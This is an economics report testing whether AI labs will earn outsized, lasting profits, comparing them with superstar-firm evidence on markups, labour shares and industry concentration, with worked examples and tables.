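# Will AI developers capture an outsized share of economic value? Testing the winner-takes-most pattern

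## What is being tested, and what "outsized" means

Value capture is the part of the gain from a technology that a given party keeps as profit. In artificial intelligence, the term usually refers to profit kept by AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The labs pay to build models (training) and to run them for customers (serving). Both require large amounts of computing capacity (compute), which investors have funded because they expect large profits later.

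Economists describe a market as winner-takes-most when a small advantage brings one or a few firms most of the sales or profit. This report tests whether AI labs are heading toward such a market. Other industries offer a precedent. *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020) found that the average US markup, the gap between a product's price and the cost of producing one more unit, rose from 21% of that cost in 1980 to 61%. The median markup did not change, and the rise came mainly from the firms with the highest markups. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2017) links the growth of such highly productive, highly profitable companies to the falling share of income that goes to workers.

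### The claim

The testable claim is that AI labs will earn large and lasting economic profits because scale favours the leaders. Economic profit is what remains after all costs, including the normal return the owners' capital could earn elsewhere.

The claim can fail in several ways. The profits may be small, or rivals may compete them away after two good years. The profits may also be large and lasting for a reason unrelated to scale, such as a government licence that keeps rivals out, in which case we would learn little from the comparison with other industries.

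The argument from scale is that a lab with more customers can spread its fixed costs over more of them. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) lists a large fixed cost for training a model, a smaller fixed cost for adapting it to each use, and a low cost of running it. The same model can also correct prose, plan holidays and find errors in code, so the training cost is spread across many markets. Yet Korinek and Vipra also found fierce competition. By November 2024, sixteen labs had models better than the original GPT-4, which had been well ahead of everything else a year before. Many observers thought that prices barely covered running costs.

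Although Dario Amodei has an obvious interest in the matter as Anthropic's chief executive, he made only a milder version of the claim to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. He expects three or perhaps four leading labs, as in cloud computing, because a newcomer would have to risk something like $100 billion and its arrival would push margins down. He said margins in such a market "are not astronomical, but they're not zero". He also conceded, as a counter-argument, that if AI models learn to build AI models, the ability to make them could spread through the whole economy.

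Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, think the labs have made the wrong bet, because a business can switch between models by changing a setting, while the labs' own suppliers are close to monopolists. Their cautionary example is EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. EMI reinvested its scanner revenue to stay ahead, and by 1980 it needed a rescue. They accept that labs can turn a profit, and that in some uses, such as coding, a lab may learn enough from its customers to pull well ahead of its rivals.

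### Two claims that are easy to confuse with it

One claim is that leading firms which use AI will pull ahead of their competitors. This concerns banks, retailers and manufacturers, and could be true or false regardless of what happens to the labs. *AI and the Economy* (2026) describes AI as both strengthening incumbents and creating opportunities for new firms. Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect much of the gain to go to organisations that rebuild their work around AI. Their example is a tax authority looking for fraud. Existing models can already do much of the analysis, but officials must still justify every adverse decision in law and defend it on appeal, so a slightly better model adds little. If that is typical, success among the users of AI is a reason to doubt the claim about labs, because gains that users keep are not paid to labs.

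The other is that AI will raise capital's share of income in general. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an extreme case in which compute can do any work that people do. No employer will then pay a worker more than the cost of the compute that could replace them, so total wages have a ceiling while compute and output keep growing. Labour's share of income therefore falls towards zero and compute's rises towards one.

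All of this happens in a competitive market, where each worker and each unit of compute earns what it adds to output. Because the model assumes constant returns to scale, those payments add up to the economy's entire output. Owners of data centres grow rich, but nobody earns an economic profit from having the best AI model. A falling labour share across the economy is therefore weak evidence about the labs' profits. The labs could also be hugely profitable while still too small to affect the national figures.

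### A small firm with a high mark-up and no economic profit

A hypothetical firm translates documents with software and charges $10 per document. Translating one more document costs it $3 for rented computing and $1 in wages for a person who checks the result, so its marginal cost is $4. Its mark-up, the price divided by marginal cost, is 2.5.

The firm also has fixed costs, which stay the same however many documents it sells in a year. Its engineers and managers, whom economists call overhead labour, cost $300,000. The owners have invested $2 million in software and equipment, which lose $100,000 in value each year. The owners could have earned 10% on that money elsewhere at similar risk, so the normal return is another $200,000. The table shows a year in which the firm sells 100,000 documents and a year in which it sells 200,000.

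| | 100,000 documents | 200,000 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Computing and checking, at $4 each | $400,000 | $800,000 |
| Overhead labour | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Wear on software and equipment | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Normal return on $2 million | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Economic profit | $0 | $600,000 |
| Mark-up | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Gross margin | 60% | 60% |
| Labour share | 57% | 36% |

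Gross margin is revenue minus the direct cost of what the firm sold, as a percentage of revenue. Companies often publish it, and here it is another way of expressing the mark-up. If direct costs are 40% of revenue, gross margin is 60% and price is 2.5 times direct cost. Labour share is pay divided by value added, and value added is revenue minus what the firm buys from others. With 100,000 documents, pay is $400,000 of the $700,000 of value added.

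In the smaller year, the firm's accountant would report a profit of $200,000, because accountants do not count the normal return as a cost. But the owners would be only as well off as if they had invested their money elsewhere. A firm can therefore have a mark-up of 2.5 and a gross margin of 60% and still make no economic profit.

Syverson (2024), in *Markups and Markdowns*, gives the general relation, which follows almost entirely from the definitions:

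mark-up = (revenue ÷ total cost) × (average cost ÷ marginal cost)

Total cost here includes the normal return. In the smaller year, revenue equals total cost and average cost ($10) is 2.5 times marginal cost, so the whole mark-up goes to cover fixed costs. In the larger year, the mark-up is still 2.5, but average cost has dropped to $7, which is 1.75 times marginal cost. Price is now about 1.43 times average cost, and the difference between the two is economic profit. Knowing the mark-up alone is therefore not enough to tell whether there is any economic profit.

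The larger year also illustrates the argument from scale and its weakness, which is that a profit of $600,000 attracts imitators. If an identical firm enters and takes half the customers at the same price, each firm sells 100,000 documents and earns only the normal return. Hall's *New Evidence on the Markup of Prices Over Marginal Costs* makes the general point that where entry is free, price settles at average cost, which may still be well above marginal cost. The claim about AI labs therefore holds only if something keeps competitors out.

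Amodei gave Patel a version of this arithmetic for a lab, with made-up figures. A model costs $1 billion to train. The following year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to serve, a gross margin of 75%, so over its life it makes a profit of $2 billion. But that same year the lab spends $10 billion training the next model, so the company as a whole loses money.

Patel objected that training the next model is part of the business, since a lab that stopped would have perhaps two months of profit before rivals overtook it. Amodei answered that training budgets must level off at some point, because compute cannot keep tripling every year in an economy that grows far more slowly. He is probably right about that, but it doesn't settle how large the budgets will be once they stop growing. A lab that must spend its whole gross margin on training every year is in the same position as the translation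 firm with 100,000 documents.

### From chip maker to customer

AI labs sit in the middle of a chain. Chip makers sell processors to cloud companies, which fill data centres with them and rent out the compute. Labs rent that compute to train and serve models. Application makers pay the labs for each token, a small unit of text that a model reads or writes, and sell products such as coding assistants to the final customers. Vontobel's *Open vs. closed models* (2026), an asset manager's guide to the industry, shows that the high reported margins are at the chip end, while most labs still report operating losses. The layers overlap, since labs also sell directly to the public and Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns both a lab and a cloud business. The OECD's policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) lists risks to competition in every layer, so there is no particular reason to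 expect that any market power in the chain will belong to the labs.

### Three yardsticks for "outsized"

The excess return is the labs' yearly profit as a percentage of the capital invested in them, minus the cost of capital, which is what investors could earn elsewhere at the same risk. Ordinary companies earn little excess return. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, put the average after-tax return of US non-financial corporations over four decades at 5.9% a year, very close to their cost of capital.

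Risk makes this yardstick hard to apply. If investors back four equal labs and three fail, the survivor has to earn roughly four times the normal amount for the investors as a group to match a normal return. Looking only at the survivor would make the group's normal return look outsized.

The share of chain profit is the labs' economic profit divided by the total economic profit of all the companies from chip maker to application maker. It shows who has the bargaining power but not how large the profits are, so the labs could take most of a very small total.

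The share of total gain also counts what the final customers keep. A customer who would have paid $30 for a translation and pays $10 keeps $20. Vontobel writes that this surplus "appears on no income statement", which makes this share the hardest of the three to measure. It is also the closest to what people mean by a share of AI's economic value.

Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep about 7% of the gain from an innovation in its first year, based on the relation between profit margins and productivity growth in US nonfarm business from 1948 to 2001. He assumed that this share shrinks by about 20% a year as others imitate or improve on the idea, which leaves innovators under 3% after five years, while everyone else continues to benefit. He took the 20% rate from data on patent renewals because he could not estimate it reliably from his own data. Over the whole life of an innovation, he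 estimated that innovators keep about 2.2% of the gain, with estimates ranging from 1.3% to 3.3%. That figure is an average, and the share seems to vary widely between industries, with drug companies keeping a good deal and farmers very little despite rapid gains in productivity. So 2.2% is a sensible starting point for AI, but labs could well end up some way above or below it.

The measures can lead to different conclusions. The next table shows three invented futures for the labs as a group, assuming a 10% cost of capital. Amounts are in billions of dollars a year, except for the capital invested.

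| | Powerful suppliers | Weak suppliers | Costly labs, modest gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital invested in the labs | 200 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Labs' profit before the normal return | 50 | 50 | 120 |
| Labs' economic profit | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Economic profit of the rest of the chain | 270 | 20 | 30 |
| Gain that final customers keep | 2,700 | 2,950 | 150 |
| Excess return | 15 points | 15 points | 2 points |
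| Share of chain profit | 10% | 60% | 40% |
| Share of total gain | 1% | 1% | 10% |

When suppliers are powerful, the labs' shareholders do very well, even though chip makers and others take nine-tenths of the chain's profit. When suppliers are weak, the labs dominate the chain but keep a smaller share of the total gain than Nordhaus's average innovator. In the last column, the labs keep more than four times that innovator's share, but their investors gain little relative to the capital they put in.

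A lab must first earn an excess return, because without one there is no economic profit to take a share of. A lab that passes only on that measure has been a good investment. A lab's share of the value of AI is outsized only if the lab also scores high on one of the other two measures.

### The order of the test

The test starts with predictions of what a lab's costs, prices and labour share should look like if the labs are becoming superstar firms. Data on leading firms in other industries come next, because there is little point in asking whether labs fit the pattern if it is weaker than its reputation. The test then turns to the labs' cost structure and the mark-ups that their accounts imply. A mark-up on a single date does not show whether profits last, so the next step is to follow prices and technical leads over time. The gains can only then be divided among chip makers, cloud companies,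 labs and customers, and the result compared with what investors in the labs are already paying for. The last step is to specify, with numbers and dates, which results would refute the claim, before the results come in.

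## Deriving the predictions: why a leading firm has a low labour share and a high mark-up

When the translation firm doubled its sales, its labour share fell from 57% to 36%, although its mark-up stayed at 2.5. The whole fall came from overhead, as the pay of engineers and managers dropped from 43% to 21% of value added while wages for checking documents stayed at 14%. A higher mark-up would also have lowered the labour share. *Concentrating on the Fall of the Labor Share* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2017) combines both effects in one short formula, which explains why a superstar firm should have a high mark-up and a low labour share.

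### The labour-share formula

A firm makes output Y from capital K and variable labour V, the staff whose numbers rise and fall with output:

Y = A Vᵃ K¹⁻ᵃ

A is the firm's efficiency. A leading firm has a high A, so it produces more with the same staff and machines. The exponent a measures how much output depends on labour. If a is 0.6, 1% more variable labour, V, yields about 0.6% more output. The firm also needs a fixed amount of overhead labour, F, so its total labour is L = V + F.

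One more unit of variable labour costs the wage, w, and adds aY/V to output. Extra output made this way therefore costs wV/(aY) per unit, which is the firm's marginal cost, c. (The firm could use extra capital instead, but if it keeps its costs as low as possible, the marginal cost is the same either way.) Rearranging gives the pay of variable labour:

wV = a c Y

Value added is PY, where P is the price. Dividing both sides by it leaves a × c/P on the right. The mark-up m is P/c, so variable labour receives a/m of value added. Adding overhead pay gives the labour share, S:

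S = a/m + wF/(PY)

Autor and colleagues derive the same equation, in different notation, from profit maximisation. They reach the same result because a profit-maximising firm expands until the revenue from one more unit equals its marginal cost. Their longer article, *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, keeps only a/m in the main text and moves the overhead term to a footnote.

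With no mark-up and no overhead, labour would get 60% of value added and capital 40%. A mark-up of m divides both shares by m, so capital gets (1 − a)/m. Whatever remains after these payments and overhead pay is economic profit.

### Why size matters

Leading firms have a lower labour share because they spread overhead labour over more sales, not because they need less of it than small firms. The formula gives every firm the same overhead, F, but the labour share would still fall with size if overhead grew more slowly than the firm. For example, a firm ten times larger that needs five times as many managers spends half as large a share of its value added on them.

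The mark-up term differs between large and small firms for a separate reason. In the longer article, Autor and colleagues rely on Marshall's second law of demand, which holds that buyers react less to a price change when the price is low and they already buy a lot. An efficient firm sells a lot at a low price, so it can charge a higher mark-up before customers leave.

The Cournot model, the standard model of competition between a few sellers of an identical product, gives a similar result. A firm's mark-up is e ÷ (e − its market share), where e is the percentage by which total demand falls when the price rises by 1%. If e is 1.2, a firm with a fifth of the market has a mark-up of 1.2 and a firm with two-fifths has a mark-up of 1.5. Both charge the same price, so the larger firm's higher mark-up comes entirely from its lower marginal cost.

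Other common models give every firm in an industry the same mark-up, and there overhead alone separates large firms from small.

### Two firms and an industry

Suppose a is 0.6 for two firms. The small firm has a mark-up of 1.2 and pays 10 for overhead labour out of value added of 100. The large firm has a mark-up of 1.5 and pays the same 10 out of value added of 1,000.

Small firm: S = 0.6/1.2 + 10/100 = 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.60

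Large firm: S = 0.6/1.5 + 10/1,000 = 0.40 + 0.01 = 0.41

The gap is 0.19, of which the mark-up contributes 0.10 and overhead 0.09.

If an industry has 50 of the small firms and five of the large ones, each group produces half of the industry's value added of 10,000. The industry's labour share is halfway between 0.60 and 0.41, at 0.505. Suppose 30 small firms then close and three new large firms take over their business. Large firms now produce 80% of value added, and the industry's labour share is 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.41 = 0.448. It has fallen by almost six percentage points, although no surviving firm's labour share has changed. The median firm is still a small one that pays 60% of its value added to labour. The average mark-up, weighted by value added, has risen from 1.35 to 1.44, while the median is still 1.2.

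The example leaves out the cause of the shift, which in the longer article's model is tougher competition, for instance because customers can compare prices online. Tougher competition drives weak firms out, but it also forces the survivors to cut their mark-ups, which raises the labour share inside each firm. If the mark-ups in the example fell to 1.15 and 1.3 while the large firms' weight rose to 80%, the industry's labour share would end up at 0.502, almost where it began.

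Which effect is larger depends on how unequal firms are in productivity. Autor and colleagues show that the aggregate labour share falls if productivity is more skewed across firms than a Pareto distribution, the standard description of very unequal quantities such as firm sizes. If productivity follows a Pareto distribution exactly, as many models assume for convenience, the two effects cancel. If it is less skewed, the labour share rises. Nobody can observe the underlying distribution, so theory alone does not settle whether the labour share should fall.

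### The same labour share without the high mark-up

Another large firm could have the same mark-up as the small firm, 1.2, but have automated more of its work, so that a is only 0.48. Its labour share would be 0.48/1.2 + 0.01 = 0.41, the same as that of the large firm with the mark-up of 1.5. The table shows where each firm's value added goes.

| | Small firm | Large firm, high mark-up | Large firm, more automated |
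|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Mark-up | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Value added | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Variable labour | 50 | 400 | 400 |
| Overhead labour | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Capital, including its normal return | 33 | 267 | 433 |
| Economic profit | 7 | 323 | 157 |
| Labour share | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The two large firms cannot be distinguished by their payrolls and value added, yet one makes twice the economic profit of the other. In a more extreme case, with a at 0.40 and no mark-up, the labour share is again 0.41, but the firm makes a loss of 10 because it has nothing left to cover its overhead.

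So a firm with a low labour share does not necessarily have a high mark-up. Foster, Haltiwanger and Tuttle (2026), in *Rising Markups or Changing Technology?*, explain that an input's share of revenue depends on both the mark-up and how strongly output responds to the input. The share is visible in a firm's accounts, but researchers have to estimate the response, usually for a whole industry at a time. If leading firms in the industry use different technology, the estimate will be wrong for them and the error will appear as a mark-up. The third column is a realistic case, since Foster and colleagues found that output responds less to materials in larger manufacturing firms. Lyu (2026), in *Minimum Wages, Firm Size Distribution, and the Labor Share*, makes the related theoretical point that if large firms use more capital per worker, a shift of business towards them lowers the aggregate labour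 share even under perfect competition.

The derivation also assumes that the firm can adjust its variable labour freely and has no influence over wages. Fernald, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Micro and Macro Perspectives on Production-Based Markups*, call estimating mark-ups this way "an exercise in naming a residual", because everything the model leaves out ends up in the estimated mark-up. If a firm can hold wages down, for example, the formula will give it a high mark-up even if it has no power over its customers.

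### Automation and software

The formula takes a and m as given. Three more detailed models explain why they might differ between large and small firms.

*Automation and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Firooz, Liu and Wang, 2025) models firms that can produce with workers alone or pay a fixed cost each period to use robots as well. Suppose the fixed cost is 20 and robots cut other costs by 10%. A firm with costs of 1,000 would save 100, so it automates. A firm with costs of 100 would save only 10, so it doesn't. Automation lowers the large firm's marginal cost, and it wins customers from the small one. As the large firm grows, its customers become less sensitive to price, so its mark-up also rises. Because robots do part of the extra work, the firm's share of industry sales grows more than its share of employment.

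The effect can reverse. If robots become cheap enough to save 25%, the small firm also automates and starts to catch up. When Firooz and colleagues fitted the model to US manufacturing, the fall of about 40% in robot prices over two decades explained about half of the rise in sales concentration, but a large enough further fall would reduce concentration. A technology that only leaders can afford may therefore favour them only for a while.

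Hubmer and Restrepo (2021), in *Not a Typical Firm*, derive a similar pattern by assuming that firms pay a fixed cost to automate each task. As capital gets cheaper, large firms automate more tasks and the aggregate labour share falls, while the median firm stays labour-intensive and its labour share rises. The model can therefore produce the superstar pattern in labour shares with only a small role for mark-ups.

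Software raises the mark-up more directly. *Market Power and Innovation in the Intangible Economy* (De Ridder, 2024) studies intangible inputs, which are production inputs without physical form, such as software. Developing and maintaining software is a fixed cost, and using it for one more unit of output costs almost nothing. In the model, a firm can pay for software that lowers its marginal cost to a fraction s of its original level. Competition limits the firm's price to its rival's cost multiplied by q, the firm's lead in quality. The mark-up is therefore q/s.

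A firm with a quality lead of 1.2 and no software has a mark-up of 1.2. If software then cuts its marginal cost by a fifth, s is 0.8 and the mark-up rises to 1.5 with no change in price. Revenue minus variable cost rises from 17% of sales to 33%, but the firm still has to pay for the software. If that takes 10% of sales, 23% is left, so profit rises by much less than the higher mark-up alone would imply. The firm must also keep spending to maintain its software, which loses 30 to 40% of its value each year according to an estimate De Ridder cites.

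In this model, some firms become leaders because they use software better than others. A firm that uses it well can undercut its rivals on price, so it can keep its customers even when a rival develops a somewhat better product. Potential rivals foresee this and invest less in new products. De Ridder estimates that fixed costs grew from 13% to 23% of total costs at listed US firms between 1979 and 2015, but on his account this growth would not have produced dominant firms if all firms had been equally good at using software.

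### When firms leave and nothing else changes

*Scale Economies and Aggregate Productivity* (Kariel and Savagar, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to doubt the overhead part of the argument. If fixed costs rise, some firms can no longer cover them and leave the market. In the paper's model, just enough firms leave to keep total overhead at the same share of output.

The firms in the model differ in productivity, but the arithmetic is easier to see with ten identical firms, each with value added of 100 and overhead pay of 10. Overhead pay then doubles to 20 per firm, five firms close, and the other five double their value added to 200. Total overhead pay is still 100 out of 1,000. Each remaining firm has twice the market share, but labour's share and the profit share of the industry's value added are unchanged. Similarly, more expensive training could reduce the number of AI labs without increasing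 the total profit they divide.

Kariel and Savagar also find, assuming a Pareto distribution, that a higher mark-up across the economy raises the aggregate labour share, the reverse of what a/m suggests for a single firm. High mark-ups keep inefficient firms in business, each with its own overhead staff. The extra overhead pay outweighs the fall in a/m, and the profit share falls.

These results come from a model in which every firm has the same mark-up and new firms can enter whenever they expect to cover their costs. The model therefore leaves out differences in mark-ups, which account for 0.10 of the 0.19 gap between the two firms in the example. The objection is strong against the view that rising fixed costs alone produce superstar profits, but much weaker against the view that leaders gain because they can charge more above cost than others.

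### What the model predicts

The first six rows of the table cover the seven predictions that Autor and colleagues derive. The last two rows come from Firooz and colleagues and from De Ridder. The right-hand column applies each prediction to AI labs.

| | Across industries | Among AI labs |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | The largest firms gain a growing share of sales | A few labs gain a growing share of spending on models |
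| Productivity | Productivity grows fastest where concentration rises most | Labs that gain customers have better models or lower serving costs |
| Mark-ups | The aggregate mark-up rises more than the typical firm's | The largest labs have higher mark-ups than smaller ones |
| Labour share | It falls most where concentration rises most | Pay falls relative to value added as a lab grows |
| Source of the fall | Business moves to firms with low labour shares, most of all in concentrating industries | Customers move to the labs with low labour shares |
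| Other countries | Similar patterns appear wherever the same change in technology or competition occurs | Labs outside the United States show the same pattern |
| Employment | Sales concentrate more than employment | The largest labs have the most revenue per employee |
| Cost structure | Fixed costs rise and marginal costs fall as firms use more software | Spending on training rises while the cost of serving a token falls |

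The prediction about productivity helps separate superstar firms from protected ones. If leaders grow because regulation or weak antitrust enforcement keeps rivals out, concentration can also rise and the labour share fall, but Autor and colleagues expect the concentrating industries to be less productive and less dynamic. In De Ridder's model, however, the rise of software first speeds up productivity growth and later slows it, so a slowdown years after an industry has concentrated would fit either his account of superstar firms or one based on protection.

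The labour share is the least useful measure for AI labs, and can do little more than support other evidence, because it depends heavily on whether a lab owns its computers. Rented compute is a purchase from another company, so it does not count towards the lab's value added. A lab with revenue of 10 that pays 2 to its staff and 6 to a cloud company has value added of 4 and a labour share of 50%. If it owned the data centres instead, and electricity and other purchases were negligible, its value added would be 10 and its labour share 20%, with the same staff, prices and customers. A lab that rents compute for training as well as serving may even have negative value added, which would make its labour share meaningless.

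High revenue per employee and rising training costs are also weak evidence, since both would appear even if labs competed their economic profits down to zero. Mark-ups are more direct evidence, provided they exceed what a lab needs to cover its fixed costs.

None of the predictions implies that the same firms will stay on top. Autor and colleagues note that an industry can remain highly concentrated while one dominant firm quickly replaces another. A leader might last longer if incumbents innovate more than newcomers or if, as in De Ridder's model, they can undercut newcomers that have better products, but those are additional assumptions. A market for AI models could pass every test in the table and still have a different leader each year, with no lab leading long enough to earn back what it spent to get there.

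## Checking the benchmark: what firm data show about labour shares and mark-ups

Economists have tested the superstar predictions on several decades of company data, mostly from the United States. There is good evidence that the largest firms gained sales in most industries and that the fall in the labour share happened mainly at large firms. The rise in mark-ups is less certain than either of these findings, although it is quoted most often.

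### The US Economic Census, 1982 to 2012

The US Economic Census collects sales and payroll data every five years from all establishments in the sectors it covers. Autor and colleagues used it to follow 676 industries in six sectors, which provide about 80% of US employment and output. Only the manufacturing data include value added, so to compare sectors, they measured the labour share as payroll divided by sales. This ratio is lower than payroll's share of value added (in manufacturing, 14% against 32%), but it can still show the direction of change.

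They measured concentration as the four largest firms' share of an industry's sales, then split the change in each sector's labour share into parts. One part is the change in the simple average labour share of surviving firms, which counts a corner shop and Walmart equally. Another, which they call reallocation, is the change in the gap between that average and the sales-weighted average. The gap widens when sales shift to firms with low labour shares. The rest comes from firms opening and closing.

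The table gives the results in percentage points. It covers 1982 to 2012, except that utilities, transport and finance start in 1992.

| | Rise in top four firms' share of sales, per five years | Total change in labour share | Average surviving firm | Reallocation | Openings and closures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 1.0 | −6.7 | −1.7 | −4.5 | −0.5 |
| Retail | 2.3 | −0.9 | +4.4 | −5.4 | +0.2 |
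| Wholesale | 0.8 | −0.1 | +4.7 | −4.6 | −0.2 |
| Services | 0.8 | +0.2 | +1.7 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| Utilities and transport | 1.1 | −1.8 | +0.4 | −3.3 | +1.1 |
| Finance | 1.8 | +3.3 | +4.9 | −0.8 | −0.9 |

Concentration rose and reallocation lowered the labour share in every sector. Outside manufacturing, the average surviving firm's labour share rose, as the superstar model predicts when tougher competition squeezes ordinary firms. However, the labour share fell only slightly overall in most sectors, and it rose in finance, although Autor and colleagues distrust the Census figures for that sector. The pattern is clearest in manufacturing, where payroll fell by 16 percentage points from 41% of value added, and reallocation among surviving firms accounted for 13 of those points.

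This method can count changes inside large firms as "reallocation", so the name is slightly misleading. Suppose one large firm produces 80% of an industry's value added and nine small firms share the rest. No customer changes supplier, but the large firm automates and its labour share falls from 40% to 30%. The industry's labour share then falls by 8 points. The simple average across the ten firms falls by only 1 point, so the other 7 count as reallocation. When Autor and colleagues tried methods that give more weight to changes inside large firms, the within-firm part grew, mostly because of the largest firms. The Census data therefore show that the fall happened at large firms, but not how much of it came from customers moving there.

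The evidence linking concentration to the labour share is stronger. In manufacturing, a rise of 10 percentage points in the top four firms' share of sales is associated with a fall of about 1.5 points in payroll's share of value added over the same five years. Autor and colleagues also made 36 estimates of how concentration relates to payroll's share of sales, using three measures of concentration and two time spans for each of six sectors. All 36 estimates are negative, and 28 are statistically significant at the 10% level. Autor and colleagues calculate that rising concentration can account for about half of the fall in the labour share outside finance, but only a tenth in manufacturing. They call such calculations "highly speculative".

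The Census often misses the business services that manufacturers buy from others, which makes their value added look too high. This is one reason for a discrepancy cited by Fernald and colleagues: labour received 31% of value added in US manufacturing plants in 1977 according to the Census, but 58% according to national industry statistics. When Autor and colleagues subtracted an estimate of those services, the link between the labour share and concentration became more than twice as strong. The levels of the labour share are therefore doubtful, but the missing services do not seem to have created the link.

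Data from other countries are thinner but point the same way. Autor and colleagues cite an OECD study in which the top tenth of European companies increased its share of sales between 2001 and 2012, by 2 percentage points in manufacturing and 3 in services. In 12 of 14 European countries, labour shares fell more where concentration rose more over the five years to 2011, although most of the individual estimates are too imprecise to be strong evidence. In all six countries where Autor and colleagues could follow individual manufacturers, reallocation between firms lowered the labour share more than changes at the average firm did.

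### From company accounts to a mark-up

Neither the Census nor company accounts record marginal cost. De Loecker and colleagues infer it from what companies spend on variable inputs, using the same reasoning as the labour-share formula but for all variable inputs together:

mark-up = output elasticity × (revenue ÷ spending on variable inputs)

The output elasticity is the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1% more variable inputs. For the translation firm it is 1, because twice as many documents take twice as much computing and checking. The formula then gives 1 × $10 ÷ $4, or 2.5, as before. For real companies, the calculation goes like this:

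1. Take revenue and cost of goods sold from each listed company's accounts. Cost of goods sold covers materials, energy and production workers, and stands in for all variable inputs.
2. Estimate the output elasticity for each sector and year, by comparing companies that use different amounts of inputs and capital.
3. Multiply the elasticity by revenue divided by cost of goods sold.
4. Average the results across companies, giving each a weight equal to its share of total sales.

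With an elasticity of 0.85, a company with revenue of 100 and cost of goods sold of 70 has a mark-up of 1.21. If cost of goods sold falls to 53, the mark-up rises to 1.60. The average mark-up rose by about this much, from 1.21 in 1980 to 1.61 in 2016. Its peak in the 1960s was 1.34. The estimated elasticities hardly changed after 1980, so almost all of the rise since then comes from revenue growing faster than cost of goods sold.

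At the 90th percentile of sales, mark-ups rose from 1.5 to 2.5, while the median did not change. In a draft, De Loecker and colleagues attributed about two-thirds of the rise in the average to business moving towards firms with high mark-ups, and the rest to higher mark-ups among the top firms. Weighting by total costs instead of sales gives a lower average mark-up and a smaller rise, because a firm with a high mark-up has large sales relative to its costs.

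### Are selling and head-office costs variable?

Cost of goods sold leaves out advertising, sales staff, executives and most research, which US accounts list separately as selling, general and administrative expenses. If these expenses grow with sales, the formula omits some variable inputs. Fernald and colleagues give the example of a company with revenue of $100 million, cost of goods sold of $70 million and selling, general and administrative expenses of $20 million. With an elasticity of 1, its mark-up is 1.43 if the latter expenses are fixed and 1.11 if they are variable.

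Traina (2018) made this change for listed US companies. Using cost of goods sold alone, he found that the average mark-up rose from 1.19 in 1950 to 1.45 in 2016. With the other expenses included, it rose only from 1.15 to 1.17. These expenses also changed fairly smoothly within each firm, like routine costs, whereas fixed costs should change in jumps.

De Loecker and colleagues reply that the mark-up still rises, from 0.98 to 1.32, when they treat overhead as a separate input. The starting level is hard to believe, since it implies that the average listed company sold its products below marginal cost, but the rise is about as steep as before.

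De Loecker and colleagues' better reply is that profit also rose. They found that overhead grew from 15% to 21% of total costs between 1980 and 2016, while profit after all costs, including capital, grew from about 1% of sales to 8%. If higher mark-ups had only paid for more overhead, profit would not have grown. The profit estimate depends on the cost of capital, for which they assume a constant 12% for depreciation and risk together. If capital became riskier, or if firms built up software and brands that their accounts do not record as capital, some of that 8% is a normal return on capital.

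Benkard and colleagues raised a different problem in 2025. The code behind the 61% figure drops the 27% of observations that lack data on selling and administrative expenses, although the main calculation doesn't use those data. The dropped observations tend to have lower mark-ups. When they are included, the rise in mark-ups is smaller and occurs mostly in finance and insurance, where costs are especially hard to measure. De Loecker and Eeckhout have defended their sample, and Benkard and colleagues have replied, so the matter is still open.

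### The difference between revenue and output

The output elasticity describes how output responds to inputs, but most accounts record only revenue. A firm with market power usually has to lower its price to sell more, so its revenue grows proportionally less than its output.

A firm might have a true mark-up of 1.5 and produce 0.9% more when it uses 1% more variable inputs. If it maximises profit, a mark-up of 1.5 means its customers buy 3% more when it cuts its price by 1%. To sell the extra 0.9%, it has to cut its price by 0.3%, so its revenue rises by only 0.6%. Its variable inputs cost 60% of its revenue, since 0.9 ÷ 1.5 = 0.6. A researcher who mistakes the response of revenue for the response of output will therefore calculate a mark-up of 0.6 ÷ 0.6 = 1, as if the firm had no market power, and would also get 1 for any other true mark-up.

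Bond, Hashemi, Kaplan and Zoch (2021) concluded that revenue data cannot reveal the output elasticity without further assumptions. *On the Non-Identification of Revenue Production Functions* (2022) supports this conclusion and adds that the missing information must come from the demand side. *Identification and Estimation of Production Function and Consumer Demand Function* (2026) shows that revenue data can be enough under monopolistic competition, in which each firm has its own product and ignores how any particular rival will react. These results are compatible because the assumption about competition supplies the missing information about demand. That assumption is reasonable for restaurants but poor for three or four AI labs that watch each other's prices.

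De Loecker and colleagues can avoid part of the problem by fixing the elasticity at 0.85, the average share of variable inputs in total cost, instead of estimating it from revenue. The mark-up then rises in much the same way. A cost share equals the elasticity only if a firm's size does not affect its cost per unit, so the level of the mark-up remains uncertain. The estimated rise is more reliable, provided that technology did not change much.

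### Market power or technology

Technology may well have changed. Hubmer and Restrepo's automation model produces the same pattern in labour shares as the superstar account, with only a small role for mark-ups, so the Census results do not favour either explanation. Automation at a large firm can look like reallocation, as the example of the ten firms shows.

Other evidence suggests that technology affects mark-up estimates a good deal. In principle, every variable input should give the same mark-up. But Raval (2023) found that between 1970 and 2010, the average mark-up in US manufacturing nearly doubled if he calculated it from labour and halved if he used materials. Automation could cause such a divergence, because a firm that replaces workers with machines spends less on labour but still needs its materials.

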